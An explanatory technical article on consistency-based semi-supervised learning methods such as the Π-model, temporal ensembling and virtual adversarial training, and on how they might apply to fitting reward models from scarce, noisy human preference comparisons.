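# Consistency-based semi-supervised learning and its use in learning rewards from scarce human feedback

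## Learning from few labels, and learning rewards from comparisons

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones. One such method, consistency regularisation, randomly alters an unlabelled example or the network itself and penalises differences between the resulting predictions. Researchers first developed these methods for classification, mostly of images, where a label names what a picture shows. They later applied them to reward learning, where a label records a person's judgement that one robot behaviour, or one answer from a language model, is better than another. These judgements are expensive to collect, while the behaviour and text being judged cost almost nothing to produce.

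### Few labels, many inputs

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns f(x), a probability for each class. Training on labelled examples minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. A large network with few labelled examples can overfit, meaning that it brings the loss close to zero by fitting the peculiarities of those examples and then does badly on new ones. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, took a lot of manual work to build. Yet it has barely enough images per category to prevent overfitting, according to *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen,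 2016).

According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020), labels typically cover one to ten per cent of the examples in the semi-supervised setting. The unlabelled inputs contain no information about what the classes are, but they do show how inputs are distributed, including which kinds are common, which are rare, and where the gaps lie. This distribution helps only if it is related to the labels, so every semi-supervised method has to assume some such relationship.

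The smoothness assumption holds that two inputs close together in a densely populated region should have the same label. The related cluster, or low-density, assumption holds that inputs form clusters whose members mostly share a class, so the boundary between classes should run through sparsely populated regions. Ouali and colleagues illustrate it with a standard toy problem in which the data form two interlocking crescents and only three points in each are labelled. Many curves separate those six points correctly, but far fewer do so without cutting through either crescent, and the unlabelled points show where the crescents lie. If the assumption does not match the data, adding unlabelled examples can make the classifier worse than training on the labelled examples alone.

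### The consistency objective

Smoothness becomes a training signal once there is a way of producing a nearby input that surely has the same label. Random alteration supplies one. A photograph of a cat shifted by a few pixels is still a photograph of a cat, and the classifier's prediction should therefore stay the same. As Sajjadi and colleagues pointed out, one can enforce this without knowing that the label is "cat", because each example belongs to one class whichever class it is. The generic objective adds such a term to the ordinary supervised loss:

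L = average of H(y, f(x)) over labelled examples + w × average of d(f(x′), f(x″)) over unlabelled examples

H is the cross-entropy, y is the correct label, x′ and x″ are two randomly altered versions of one input, and w is a weight set by the experimenter. The alteration may also act on the network, for instance through dropout, which switches off random units during a pass. The function d measures how far apart two predictions are and is zero when they are equal. Common choices are the mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions using the logarithm of their ratio. If a two-class network gives (0.9, 0.1) for one version and (0.6, 0.4) for the other, the mean squared difference is 0.09 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.23.

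This penalty moves the boundary out of crowded regions. When the boundary cuts through one, many unlabelled inputs lie so close to it that their altered versions fall on opposite sides, and each of these inputs adds to the penalty. Moving the boundary into a gap removes most of these disagreements. The labelled examples determine which label each side gets.

The labels also help prevent collapse, a training failure in which outputs become uniform or degenerate while the training signal still looks good. In the simplest case, the network returns the same probabilities for every input, which makes it useless but gives it a consistency penalty of exactly zero. The supervised term penalizes such a network, unless w is so large that the term has little effect. Ouali and colleagues warn that the network can then settle into reproducing its own earlier predictions, including the wrong ones.

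Two earlier papers used versions of this idea. In *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) added random noise to a parent network to produce many slightly different child models, and penalised variation among the children's outputs on unlabelled data. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015) ran each input through a network once with noise and once without, and added a loss for errors in reconstructing every layer's clean activations from the noisy ones to the supervised loss. They normalised the activations because constant values would otherwise be the easiest to reconstruct. Three later techniques gave the approach its lasting form: penalising disagreement between randomly perturbed passes, averaging predictions over the course of training, and using stronger augmentation on the unlabelled data.

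### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Self-training is an older method. It starts by training a classifier on the labelled examples, then runs it on the unlabelled ones and takes the most probable class for each as its pseudo-label. Examples whose pseudo-labels have a probability above a confidence threshold join the training set, and the cycle repeats until the classifier makes no more confident predictions. The weakness is that confident mistakes also become training data, and nothing in the loop can correct them. Ouali and colleagues note that such errors can grow quickly.

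Self-training makes a model's predictions more confident, while consistency regularisation makes them insensitive to a chosen set of alterations. Both train the model on its own output, and the literature often conflates them. Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.8 on an unlabelled image, and 0.8 again after the image has shifted slightly. The consistency penalty is zero and leaves the model unchanged. Self-training with a threshold below 0.8 treats the class as certain, which gives a loss of 0.22 and pushes the probability towards 1. If the probability is instead 0.99 on the original and 0.55 on the shifted copy, self-training on the original gives almost no loss, while the consistency penalty is large. Averaging predictions over time changes where the training target comes from. It has neither effect by itself, but it can be combined with both methods. Many successful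 methods mix these techniques, which makes it hard to tell from a headline result which of them produced the improvement.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and proposed learning the reward from people instead. Human judges compared two segments (short stretches of the agent's behaviour), shown as video clips of one to two seconds. They could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour in agreement with these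 judgements, and the agent trained on the scores. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

Developers of language models use the same scheme with text. A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

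To get from scores to verdicts one needs a model of the judge, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the total predicted reward of option A: the sum over the steps of a segment, or the one score of an answer. The probability that the judge prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

and the loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy

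loss = −m × log P(A over B) − (1 − m) × log P(B over A)

where m is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and one half for a tie.

Suppose a reward model gives the three steps of segment A rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and those of segment B rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, a difference of 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If the judge prefers A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the judge prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows it, with a push more than twice as strong.

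The formula is used more for convenience than as a theory of human judgement. For example, it implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance of a random answer on every query, because their judges could always press the wrong key or look away. This correction limits the predicted probability to at most 0.95.

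### A comparison as a two-class label

With this formula, fitting a reward model is ordinary classification, where the input is a pair and the label records which member was preferred. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, treats the task as binary classification with a cross-entropy loss, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it logistic regression on reward differences.

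The terms of semi-supervised learning therefore carry over almost unchanged. An unlabelled example is an unjudged preference pair, and its pseudo-label is whichever option has the higher predicted reward. Confidence grows with the gap between the two total predicted rewards, so a threshold of 0.95 admits only pairs whose totals differ by more than about 2.9. A consistency penalty compares P for a pair with P for an altered version of the same pair. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applies pseudo-labels and altered segments to simulated robots.

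The assumption that classes form separate clusters may not carry over to preference pairs. Photographs of cats and of lorries plausibly form clusters with a gap between them. For pairs, the class boundary lies wherever R(A) equals R(B), and two segments from the same agent will often be about equally good, so the boundary may run through the most crowded region of the data. A second difficulty is that the agent trains on the reward, which is a number, and the two-class prediction is only a means of fitting it. Ouali and colleagues remark that smoothness is much less helpful for regression, the prediction of numbers, than for classification. The methods could still work on preferences, but their success on images is weak evidence that they will.

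Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in the example above changes the totals to 17 and 16, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted probability is still 0.73. Even unlimited comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish the two reward functions. For language models, the added constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons do not establish that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Christiano and colleagues fixed the constant by normalizing the learned rewards to an average of zero before training the agent on them.

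The constant is often harmless, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can matter in tasks whose length varies. In a maze where the episode ends at the exit, for example, the best policy is to leave quickly if the reward is −1 per step, and never to leave if it is +1. Yet both rewards predict the same preference between any two segments of equal length.

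The scale of the reward, unlike its level, affects the data because judges are inconsistent. A judge who picks A 73% of the time implies a reward gap of 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time implies a gap of 2. A judge who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows in general form.

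If an alteration raises the scores of both options by the same amount, P does not change, so a consistency penalty on changes in P is zero even though the reward of each option has changed. The choice between penalising changes in the preference and penalising changes in the scores therefore matters in reward learning.

### The price of a verdict

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The remaining interactions were a by-product of training, and any two segments of them form an unlabelled pair.

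Judging text is slower. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of language-model reward models, reports that each pair took ten seconds to five minutes to judge and cost $0.10 to $0.70, with an output of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price in 2026 at about $1 and sometimes above $10. Time and cost rise further when the judge has to be an expert, as in medicine. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this by choosing more carefully which pairs to send to people. This approach can be combined with semi-supervised learning, which uses the pairs left unlabeled.

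Unjudged pairs of answers are far cheaper than human comparisons. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55. They also generated 214,528 conversations, each ending in two candidate answers, for $15.56. At the lower estimate, one human comparison costs as much as about 18,000 unjudged pairs, or about 9,000 after their cleaning steps removed half.

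Instead of leaving pairs unlabelled, developers can have a second language model judge them. Banerjee and colleagues did this for about one cent per pair, with 32 votes on each. On small budgets, the machine-labelled data gave better results than the human comparisons the same money would buy. Developers have nevertheless kept collecting human preferences, and the textbook reports that leading laboratories regard them as a competitive advantage. Adding more pairs does not help by itself. When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller seed set, the reward model barely improved. It improved steadily once the team filtered the additions with the help of human-verified examples.

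## Penalising disagreement between randomly perturbed passes

Dropout and data augmentation (randomly altering training examples, for instance by small shifts or rotations) help a neural network generalise. They also mean that a network in training often gives different predictions when it processes the same image twice. Sajjadi and colleagues used these differences as a training signal by penalising them.

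### Comparing every pair of passes

Their method sends each training image x through the network n times. Before pass j a random transformation T_j alters the image, and the randomness inside the network also changes from pass to pass. Writing f_j for the prediction on pass j, the transformation/stability loss for one image is

L_TS(x) = sum over all pairs j < k of ‖f_j(T_j(x)) − f_k(T_k(x))‖²

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences over the classes. Four passes give six pairs and five passes give ten. The sum equals n times the total squared distance of the predictions from their own average, so minimising it is the same as minimising the variance of the prediction across passes. The researchers applied the loss to labelled and unlabelled images alike.

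They used five passes with one software package and four with another, because the second package's batches of 128 images do not divide evenly by five. The difference hardly mattered. Extra passes also added less computation than one would expect, because training then needed fewer epochs (runs through the training data).

The randomness inside the network came from dropout and fractional max-pooling. Max-pooling shrinks the network's internal representation of an image by keeping only the largest value in each small region. The fractional version chooses the regions at random, so each pass stretches the representation slightly differently.

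### The constant solution

Like any consistency penalty, this loss is zero for a network that returns the same probabilities for every image, because it penalises only differences between the passes' predictions. With three classes, for example, every pass on an unlabelled image can give each class a probability of one third, which incurs no penalty but favours no class. To prevent this, Sajjadi and colleagues added a second loss from a companion paper.

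That loss starts from a statement in logic: exactly one class is true. For three classes, this means "class 1 and not 2 and not 3", or the same with class 2 or class 3 as the true one. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, made the statement differentiable by replacing "and" with multiplication, "not p" with 1 − p, and "or" with addition. A minus sign turns it into a loss:

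L_ME(x) = − sum over classes k of f_k × product over the other classes l of (1 − f_l)

The prediction (1, 0, 0) gives −1, the lowest possible value. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives −0.58, and one third for each class gives −0.44. A network therefore cannot minimise the loss by giving the same uncertain prediction for every input. The loss pushes every prediction towards certainty, much as self-training does, but it is not a consistency penalty because it never compares two predictions.

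It also scores each prediction separately. A network that outputs (1, 0, 0) for every image gets a loss of −1 on each and has no disagreement between passes, so it minimises both unlabelled losses. Only the labelled examples rule this out. With ten equally common classes, a network that always predicts the same class is wrong on nine labelled images in ten.

Labelled data does not always prevent a network from collapsing to a constant output. *SemiCurv* (2022), which addresses the segmentation of thin curved structures in images where background pixels far outnumber the rest, notes that classifying every pixel as background brings the squared-error penalty to zero. *An Empirical Study of the Collapsing Problem* (2020) recorded a collapse in networks that locate human body joints by producing heatmaps. During training, the average response on labelled images rose steadily, as it should, but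 the response on unlabelled images fell to zero, and accuracy on the validation images fell to 0.9%.

Some later methods deal with this by looking at many predictions together. *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) adds a penalty when the average prediction over all examples departs from an assumed distribution of classes, in practice an even one. *MUSCLE* (2020) gets a similar effect by maximising mutual information, a measure that favours an even average across the batch. Either term counts against a network that answers (1, 0, 0) every time. But a network that gives every class the same probability on every image also has an even average, an exception that *MUSCLE* acknowledges. So an even average excludes the constant that the mutual-exclusivity loss lets through, and lets through the one that it excludes. (Reward models have their own version of the problem, in which the scores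 shrink towards a single value.)

### What the two losses achieved

Sajjadi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of ten images per digit and used the whole training set as unlabelled data. They did not transform the images, so all the variation between passes came from dropout and random pooling. Training on labels alone gave a test error of 5.44%, averaged over five random choices of the 100 labelled images. Adding the transformation/stability loss cut this to 0.76%, and using both losses cut it to 0.55%. With all 60,000 labels and neither loss, the same network had an error of 0.32%.

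The drop from 0.76% to 0.55% is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the first loss alone, which was 0.61 points. With both losses, the standard deviation fell to 0.16 points, so the second loss may have helped mainly by preventing an occasional bad run.

SVHN, a set of about 73,000 photographs of house numbers, is harder. With 1% of the images labelled, or 732, both losses together lowered the error from 12.25% to 6.03%. On NORB, a set of stereo images in six classes, they lowered it from 10.01% to 2.15% with 1% of the labels, close to the 1.63% that the same network reached with all of them. With every label available, the losses made almost no difference on either dataset.

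Dropout and random pooling were the only sources of variation in these SVHN and NORB runs. Another set of runs used a different network with neither, and varied the images instead with random crops and rotations of up to 20 degrees. The error fell again, including by a factor of about 2.5 on SVHN with 1% of the labels. Altering the image and altering the network therefore both reduced error, at least on images this simple.

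It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from consistency, since most of the headline results use both losses, but the ImageNet results allow a rough estimate. With 10% of the labels, the network's top five guesses missed the correct category on 45.91% of images after training on labels alone, and on 39.84% with both losses. In the companion paper, the mutual-exclusivity loss alone, which pushes the network towards confident answers without comparing passes, reduced this error from 45.63% to 42.90%. That is a little under half of the gain from using both losses.

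### The Π-model

*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) used the same principle in a simpler form, the Π-model, which makes two passes and omits the mutual-exclusivity loss. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) uses the name Π-model for this whole line of work, including the pseudo-ensembles of 2014 and the transformation/stability loss.

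For each image i in a batch B, the network produces predictions z_i and z̃_i under different dropout, different added noise and, where the experiment uses augmentation, different small shifts and flips. The loss for the batch is

L = −(1/|B|) × sum over labelled i of log z_i[y_i] + w(t) × (1/(C|B|)) × sum over all i of ‖z_i − z̃_i‖²

Here z_i[y_i] is the probability given to the correct class, C is the number of classes, |B| is the number of images in the batch, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the epoch t.

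Suppose the two passes give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The differences are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.08. Dividing by the number of classes, three, gives about 0.027. Both passes pick the first class, so comparing only their final answers would show no disagreement. Laine and Aila stress that matching whole vectors is a much stronger requirement, because it also covers the probabilities the network gives to the other classes.

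They found that the squared difference worked slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, also got better results with the squared difference than with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They suspected that the squared difference gives less weight to the overconfidence typical of modern networks, but did not test this.

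### Why the weight has to rise slowly

Laine and Aila raise the weight over the first 80 epochs along the curve

w = w_max × (M/N) × exp(−5(1 − T)²)

where M of the N training images have labels and T goes from 0 to 1 during those epochs. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 4,000 images had labels and w_max was 100. The weight therefore starts at about 0.05, reaches 2.3 after 40 epochs and levels off at 8.

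If the weight rises too fast, they report, the network easily gets stuck in a degenerate solution that does not meaningfully classify the images. Some arithmetic on their loss suggests why. Only about eight images in a batch of 100 have labels. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on each of those eight, or 0.18 averaged over the batch. Learning to classify the labelled images perfectly can therefore reduce the loss by only 0.18. At the full weight of 8, an average squared difference of 0.023 per class between passes adds just as much to the loss.

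When an untrained network begins to tell images apart, its predictions shift with every new dropout pattern. If the penalty had a large weight at this stage, these shifts would raise it before the supervised loss had fallen very far, and the network could reach a lower total loss by giving every image the same answer. At the initial weight of 0.05, even total disagreement on every image would add only about 0.01 to the loss, so the labelled examples dominate training. By the time the penalty starts to matter, the predictions already contain useful information.

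Tarvainen and Valpola use the term "confirmation bias" for when a network's own wrong targets stop it from learning anything new. Their targets came from an averaged copy of the network rather than a second pass. They also tried giving the network two outputs, one for classification and one for consistency, with a further loss to keep them close. When the outputs were linked moderately loosely, it no longer seemed necessary to raise the consistency weight slowly. This fits the idea that the problem arises when both losses act on the same output early in training. Performance suffered when the link was too loose.

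In early tests on SVHN with 250 labels, Laine and Aila found that training tended to diverge even during the slow ramp-up, until they changed an optimiser setting.

### Two gains that cannot be compared

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the Π-model cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36%, averaged over ten runs, a relative reduction of 65%. With the same number of labels and both of their losses, Sajjadi and colleagues cut it from 13.60% to 11.29%, which is a relative reduction of only 17% but a lower final error.

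This is because the starting points differed. The baseline of 13.60% came from a network with fractional max-pooling and a wide range of augmentations, including rotation, stretching and shearing, while Laine and Aila used only small shifts and flips. They noted that the 13.60% baseline, which used no unlabelled images, was already better than any earlier semi-supervised result. A strong baseline leaves fewer errors for consistency training to remove, and through augmentation and pooling the network may already have some of what it would learn from that training, such as insensitivity to small distortions.

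Their own baseline was also weak for the network they used. Tarvainen and Valpola got 20.66% from a very similar network, after stopping the labelled-only training early to limit overfitting. Oliver and colleagues then reimplemented several methods on one standard network and gave each method and the baseline 1,000 trials of automatic tuning.

| Study | Labels only | With unlabelled images | Relative reduction |
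|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi and colleagues, both losses | 13.60% | 11.29% | 17% |
| Laine and Aila, Π-model | 34.85% | 12.36% | 65% |
| Tarvainen and Valpola, Π-model | 20.66% | 13.20% | 36% |
| Oliver and colleagues, Π-model | 20.26% | 16.37% | 19% |

All four rows are for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The size of the reported gain depends mostly on how good the labelled-only network was, because the baselines span more than twenty points and the final errors only about five. The network in the last row has about half as many parameters as the one Laine and Aila used, which may explain part of its higher final error. Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, heavily regularised network on the 4,000 labelled images alone, and its error of 13.4% was about as good as the Π-model's results on the older networks.

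Consistency helped in every row. On this task, the Π-model probably removes closer to a fifth or a third of the errors than two thirds.

### Looking for the worst perturbation

Random noise will hardly ever reveal that a prediction is fragile in just one direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any particular direction. Research on adversarial examples had shown that fragile directions exist even in networks trained with random noise, which could still change their answer after an alteration too small for people to see.

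Virtual adversarial training looks for the fragile direction and applies the consistency penalty there. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced the method, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed it for semi-supervised image classification. For each input x, the objective has two parts:

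r* = the perturbation r, of length at most ε, that maximises KL[f(x), f(x + r)]

L = supervised loss + α × average over all inputs of KL[f(x), f(x + r*)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ordinary adversarial training needs the label because it looks for the input change that most worsens the prediction of that label. Here the network's current prediction f(x) replaces the label, which is why the method is called "virtual" and can use unlabelled data. Training treats f(x) as fixed and changes only the prediction for the perturbed input. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout and tuned only ε.

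Finding r* exactly would be far too slow, but it can be approximated with a second-order expansion of the divergence around r = 0. The divergence has its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find the direction. For small r, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0, and the direction that increases it most is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

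For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, but the method never computes them. It uses power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the leading eigenvector. If H has eigenvalues 10 and 1, for example, a single step turns the direction (0.6, 0.8) into (0.99, 0.13). The product can in turn be approximated from one gradient, taken a tiny distance away from zero. In practice, the procedure is as follows:

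1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of KL[f(x), f(x + r)] with respect to r, at r = ξd, with ξ equal to one millionth.
3. Set r* to ε × g/‖g‖ and apply the consistency penalty to f(x) and f(x + r*).

One round of power iteration was enough on CIFAR-10, where one, two and four rounds gave errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much bigger than the next in their experiments, and warn that other data or models may need more rounds. Training takes at most about three times as much computation as it does without the penalty.

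Their most informative comparison kept the network fixed and changed only how the perturbation was chosen. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and no augmentation, the error was 18.56% for random perturbations and 14.87% for adversarial ones. With 100 MNIST labels, the errors were 6.81% and 1.36%, respectively. Random perturbations may do worse because they make the training signal noisier. To check this, the researchers averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step on MNIST, which reduced the noise to a level similar to the adversarial version's early in training. The random version still did worse, so the choice of direction matters in itself.

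With shifts and flips added, virtual adversarial training reached an error rate of 11.36% on CIFAR-10. Entropy minimisation, a loss that makes predictions more confident, lowered this to 10.55%, a record at the time. That 0.8-point improvement came from confidence, as did part of the mutual-exclusivity loss's gain on ImageNet. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) reports slightly higher errors for the same two setups, 11.99% and 11.26%, with a similar gap.

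The method needs no list of alterations that preserve the label. Flipping photographs relies on people knowing that a flip leaves the label unchanged, whereas the adversarial search needs only a model whose output responds smoothly to its input. The method still assumes that every change shorter than ε preserves the label, and the values of ε that worked were not very small. At the best setting for CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues describe the perturbed images as "on the verge of total corruption". With larger values of ε, the penalty smoothed predictions across images unlike any natural photograph, and performance fell.

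Virtual adversarial training still outperformed random perturbation when Oliver and colleagues retested the methods with equal tuning. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 13.86%, against 16.37% for the Π-model and 17.78% for pseudo-labels. When they reduced the number of labels on SVHN, the Π-model did increasingly badly, while virtual adversarial training continued to perform well.

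## Averaging predictions over the course of training

In the Π-model, the training target for each prediction comes from a single other pass. If that pass gives a poor prediction, the network trains towards it. Laine and Aila also proposed temporal ensembling, in which the target is a running average of the network's predictions for the same image in earlier epochs.

### One pass per image per epoch

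The method stores a vector Z_i for every training image i, with one number per class, all zero at the start. Epoch t then goes as follows:

1. The network processes each image once, under fresh dropout, noise and augmentation, and returns a prediction z_i.
2. The consistency loss is the squared difference between z_i and the image's current target z̃_i. Its weight rises slowly, as in the Π-model, and labelled images add their usual cross-entropy.
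3. After the epoch, the new prediction enters the average: Z_i ← αZ_i + (1 − α)z_i.
4. The target for the next epoch is z̃_i = Z_i / (1 − α^t).

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on old predictions decays. Laine and Aila used 0.6 in all their runs. There are no targets in the first epoch, so the consistency weight is zero.

Step 4 divides by 1 − α^t because Z_i starts at zero. After t epochs, the weights on the predictions in Z_i add up to 1 − α^t, which is well below 1 early in training. Suppose the network gives one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 in the first three epochs. With α = 0.6, the stored value is 0.36, then 0.336, then about 0.522. Dividing by 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784 gives targets of 0.9, 0.525 and about 0.665. Without the correction, the target after the first epoch would be 0.36, even though the network predicted 0.9. In the third target, the latest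 prediction has a weight of 51%, the one before it 31% and the oldest 18%.

Training is about twice as fast as with the Π-model, because each image needs one pass per epoch instead of two. Extending the average over more epochs adds no computation, whereas each extra pass in the loss of Sajjadi and colleagues does.

The average is a better target than a single pass because much of the error in a single pass is random. If these random errors were independent from one epoch to the next, an average with α = 0.6 would eventually have (1 − α)/(1 + α), or a quarter, of the variance of a single prediction, the same as the plain mean of four passes. The network's weights also change between epochs, so the average combines the outputs of several somewhat different networks. Such an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members.

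Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every epoch. If the network keeps giving the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the target for that class is also 0.9. A larger α would reduce the noise further but give more weight to earlier, less accurate predictions.

### Where the average helped

Laine and Aila compared both methods on the same network, with standard augmentation.

| Task | Π-model error | Temporal ensembling error |
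|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 12.36% | 12.16% |
| SVHN, 500 labels | 6.65% | 5.12% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 4.82% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 39.19% | 38.65% |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 labels | 26.32% | 26.30% |
| The same, plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 25.79% | 23.62% |

On CIFAR-10, the 0.2-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, but temporal ensembling is at a disadvantage in this comparison. The Π-model can flip an image the same way for both passes, which Laine and Aila found to be about half a point better than flipping independently. Temporal ensembling has to flip independently because its predictions come from different epochs.

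The gain on SVHN with 500 labels is much larger than the variation between runs. With all 73,257 labels, temporal ensembling had a slightly higher error rate than the Π-model (2.74% against 2.54%). Better targets seem to matter mainly when there are few labels to correct bad targets.

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The extra images in the last row came at random from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million, and most showed none of the hundred classes. Adding them lowered the error of temporal ensembling by 2.7 points but that of the Π-model by only 0.5. Choosing 237,000 extra images from the matching classes instead did not lower temporal ensembling's error further (23.79%). Each epoch used only 50,000 of the extra images, so a given image came up about once in ten epochs. The averaged targets helped even though they were usually that old. Part of the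 difference between the two methods may come from the consistency weight, whose maximum was 1,000 for temporal ensembling and 300 for the Π-model.

### Training on random labels

Laine and Aila also tested whether the method tolerates wrong labels by giving a share of the SVHN training images random labels before training. Ordinary supervised training lost accuracy even when this share was small. Temporal ensembling lost almost no accuracy when half the labels were random, and stayed above 90% accuracy when 80% were random.

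This is possible because the correct digit remains the most common label even when most labels are random. If a random label is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, then with half the labels random, 55% are still correct and each wrong digit accounts for only 5%. With 80% random, 28% are correct and each wrong digit accounts for 8%, so the correct digit is 3.5 times as common as any other. According to Laine and Aila, the consistency loss groups similar images into clusters with a shared prediction, and the surplus of correct labels in each cluster then determines which digit is predicted.

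The test with random labels needed a much stronger consistency loss than usual. Its maximum weight was 300 when none or 20% of the labels were random and 3,000 when half or more were, compared with 30 in most of the other experiments. Someone who does not know how many labels are wrong would have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. The published results also compare the method only with supervised training, so they do not separate the effect of averaging from that of consistency in general.

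Averaged targets can fail to protect a network from wrong labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. The network first learned the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels.

This happens because the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the label. Early in training this difference is similar for all images, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the difference on that class is only 0.05 for a correctly labelled image but 0.95 for a mislabelled one, so the wrong labels dominate the gradient.

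Liu and colleagues added a Kullback-Leibler penalty towards temporal-ensembling targets. Increasing the penalty's weight delayed the memorisation but did not prevent it, and the network also overfitted its own early predictions, whether or not they were correct. One problem is that the targets are running averages, which lag behind the current predictions. On a correctly labelled image, the target is usually less confident than the current prediction, so the penalty makes a good prediction less confident.

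They got better results by adding a different term to the loss, λ × log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩), where p is the prediction, t is the averaged target, and ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over classes of their products. This term is lowest when the prediction puts all its probability on the target's most probable class, so it also encourages confident predictions, as self-training does. Accuracy rose from 81.88% to 89.15% with 40% noise and from 53.82% to 73.86% with 80%. This does not contradict Laine and Aila's finding, because they used a different dataset, network and consistency loss. But the tolerance of noise they saw on SVHN evidently depends on more than averaged targets.

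### From random digits to human preferences

Human comparisons contain many mistakes, and a method that could learn despite them would let developers use cheaper judges or ask fewer people about each pair. The SVHN test makes this plausible, but preferences differ from digits in ways that affect whether the explanation above applies.

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so every error gives the same wrong answer. With 80% of the labels random, 60% of comparisons would still be labeled correctly and 40% incorrectly. The correct answer would be 1.5 times as common as the wrong one, compared with 3.5 times as common as any single wrong answer for the digits. Researchers often model the errors as reversed labels instead, as *RIME* (2024) does for simulated robots, and reversing half the labels leaves no information.

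Human errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by an estimate of how much better the preferred answer was. The lowest 20% made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it, which suggests that most of those labels were wrong. If wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar pairs, a consistency loss will spread the wrong answer through the whole group. As with other consistency methods, it is also possible that the pairs do not form clusters at all.

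Ordinary reward models already tolerate considerable label noise without averaging. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), their accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with a quarter of its labels randomised as with none, and moderately worse with half. Averaging may therefore help less here than on SVHN, where lower levels of noise already harmed supervised training.

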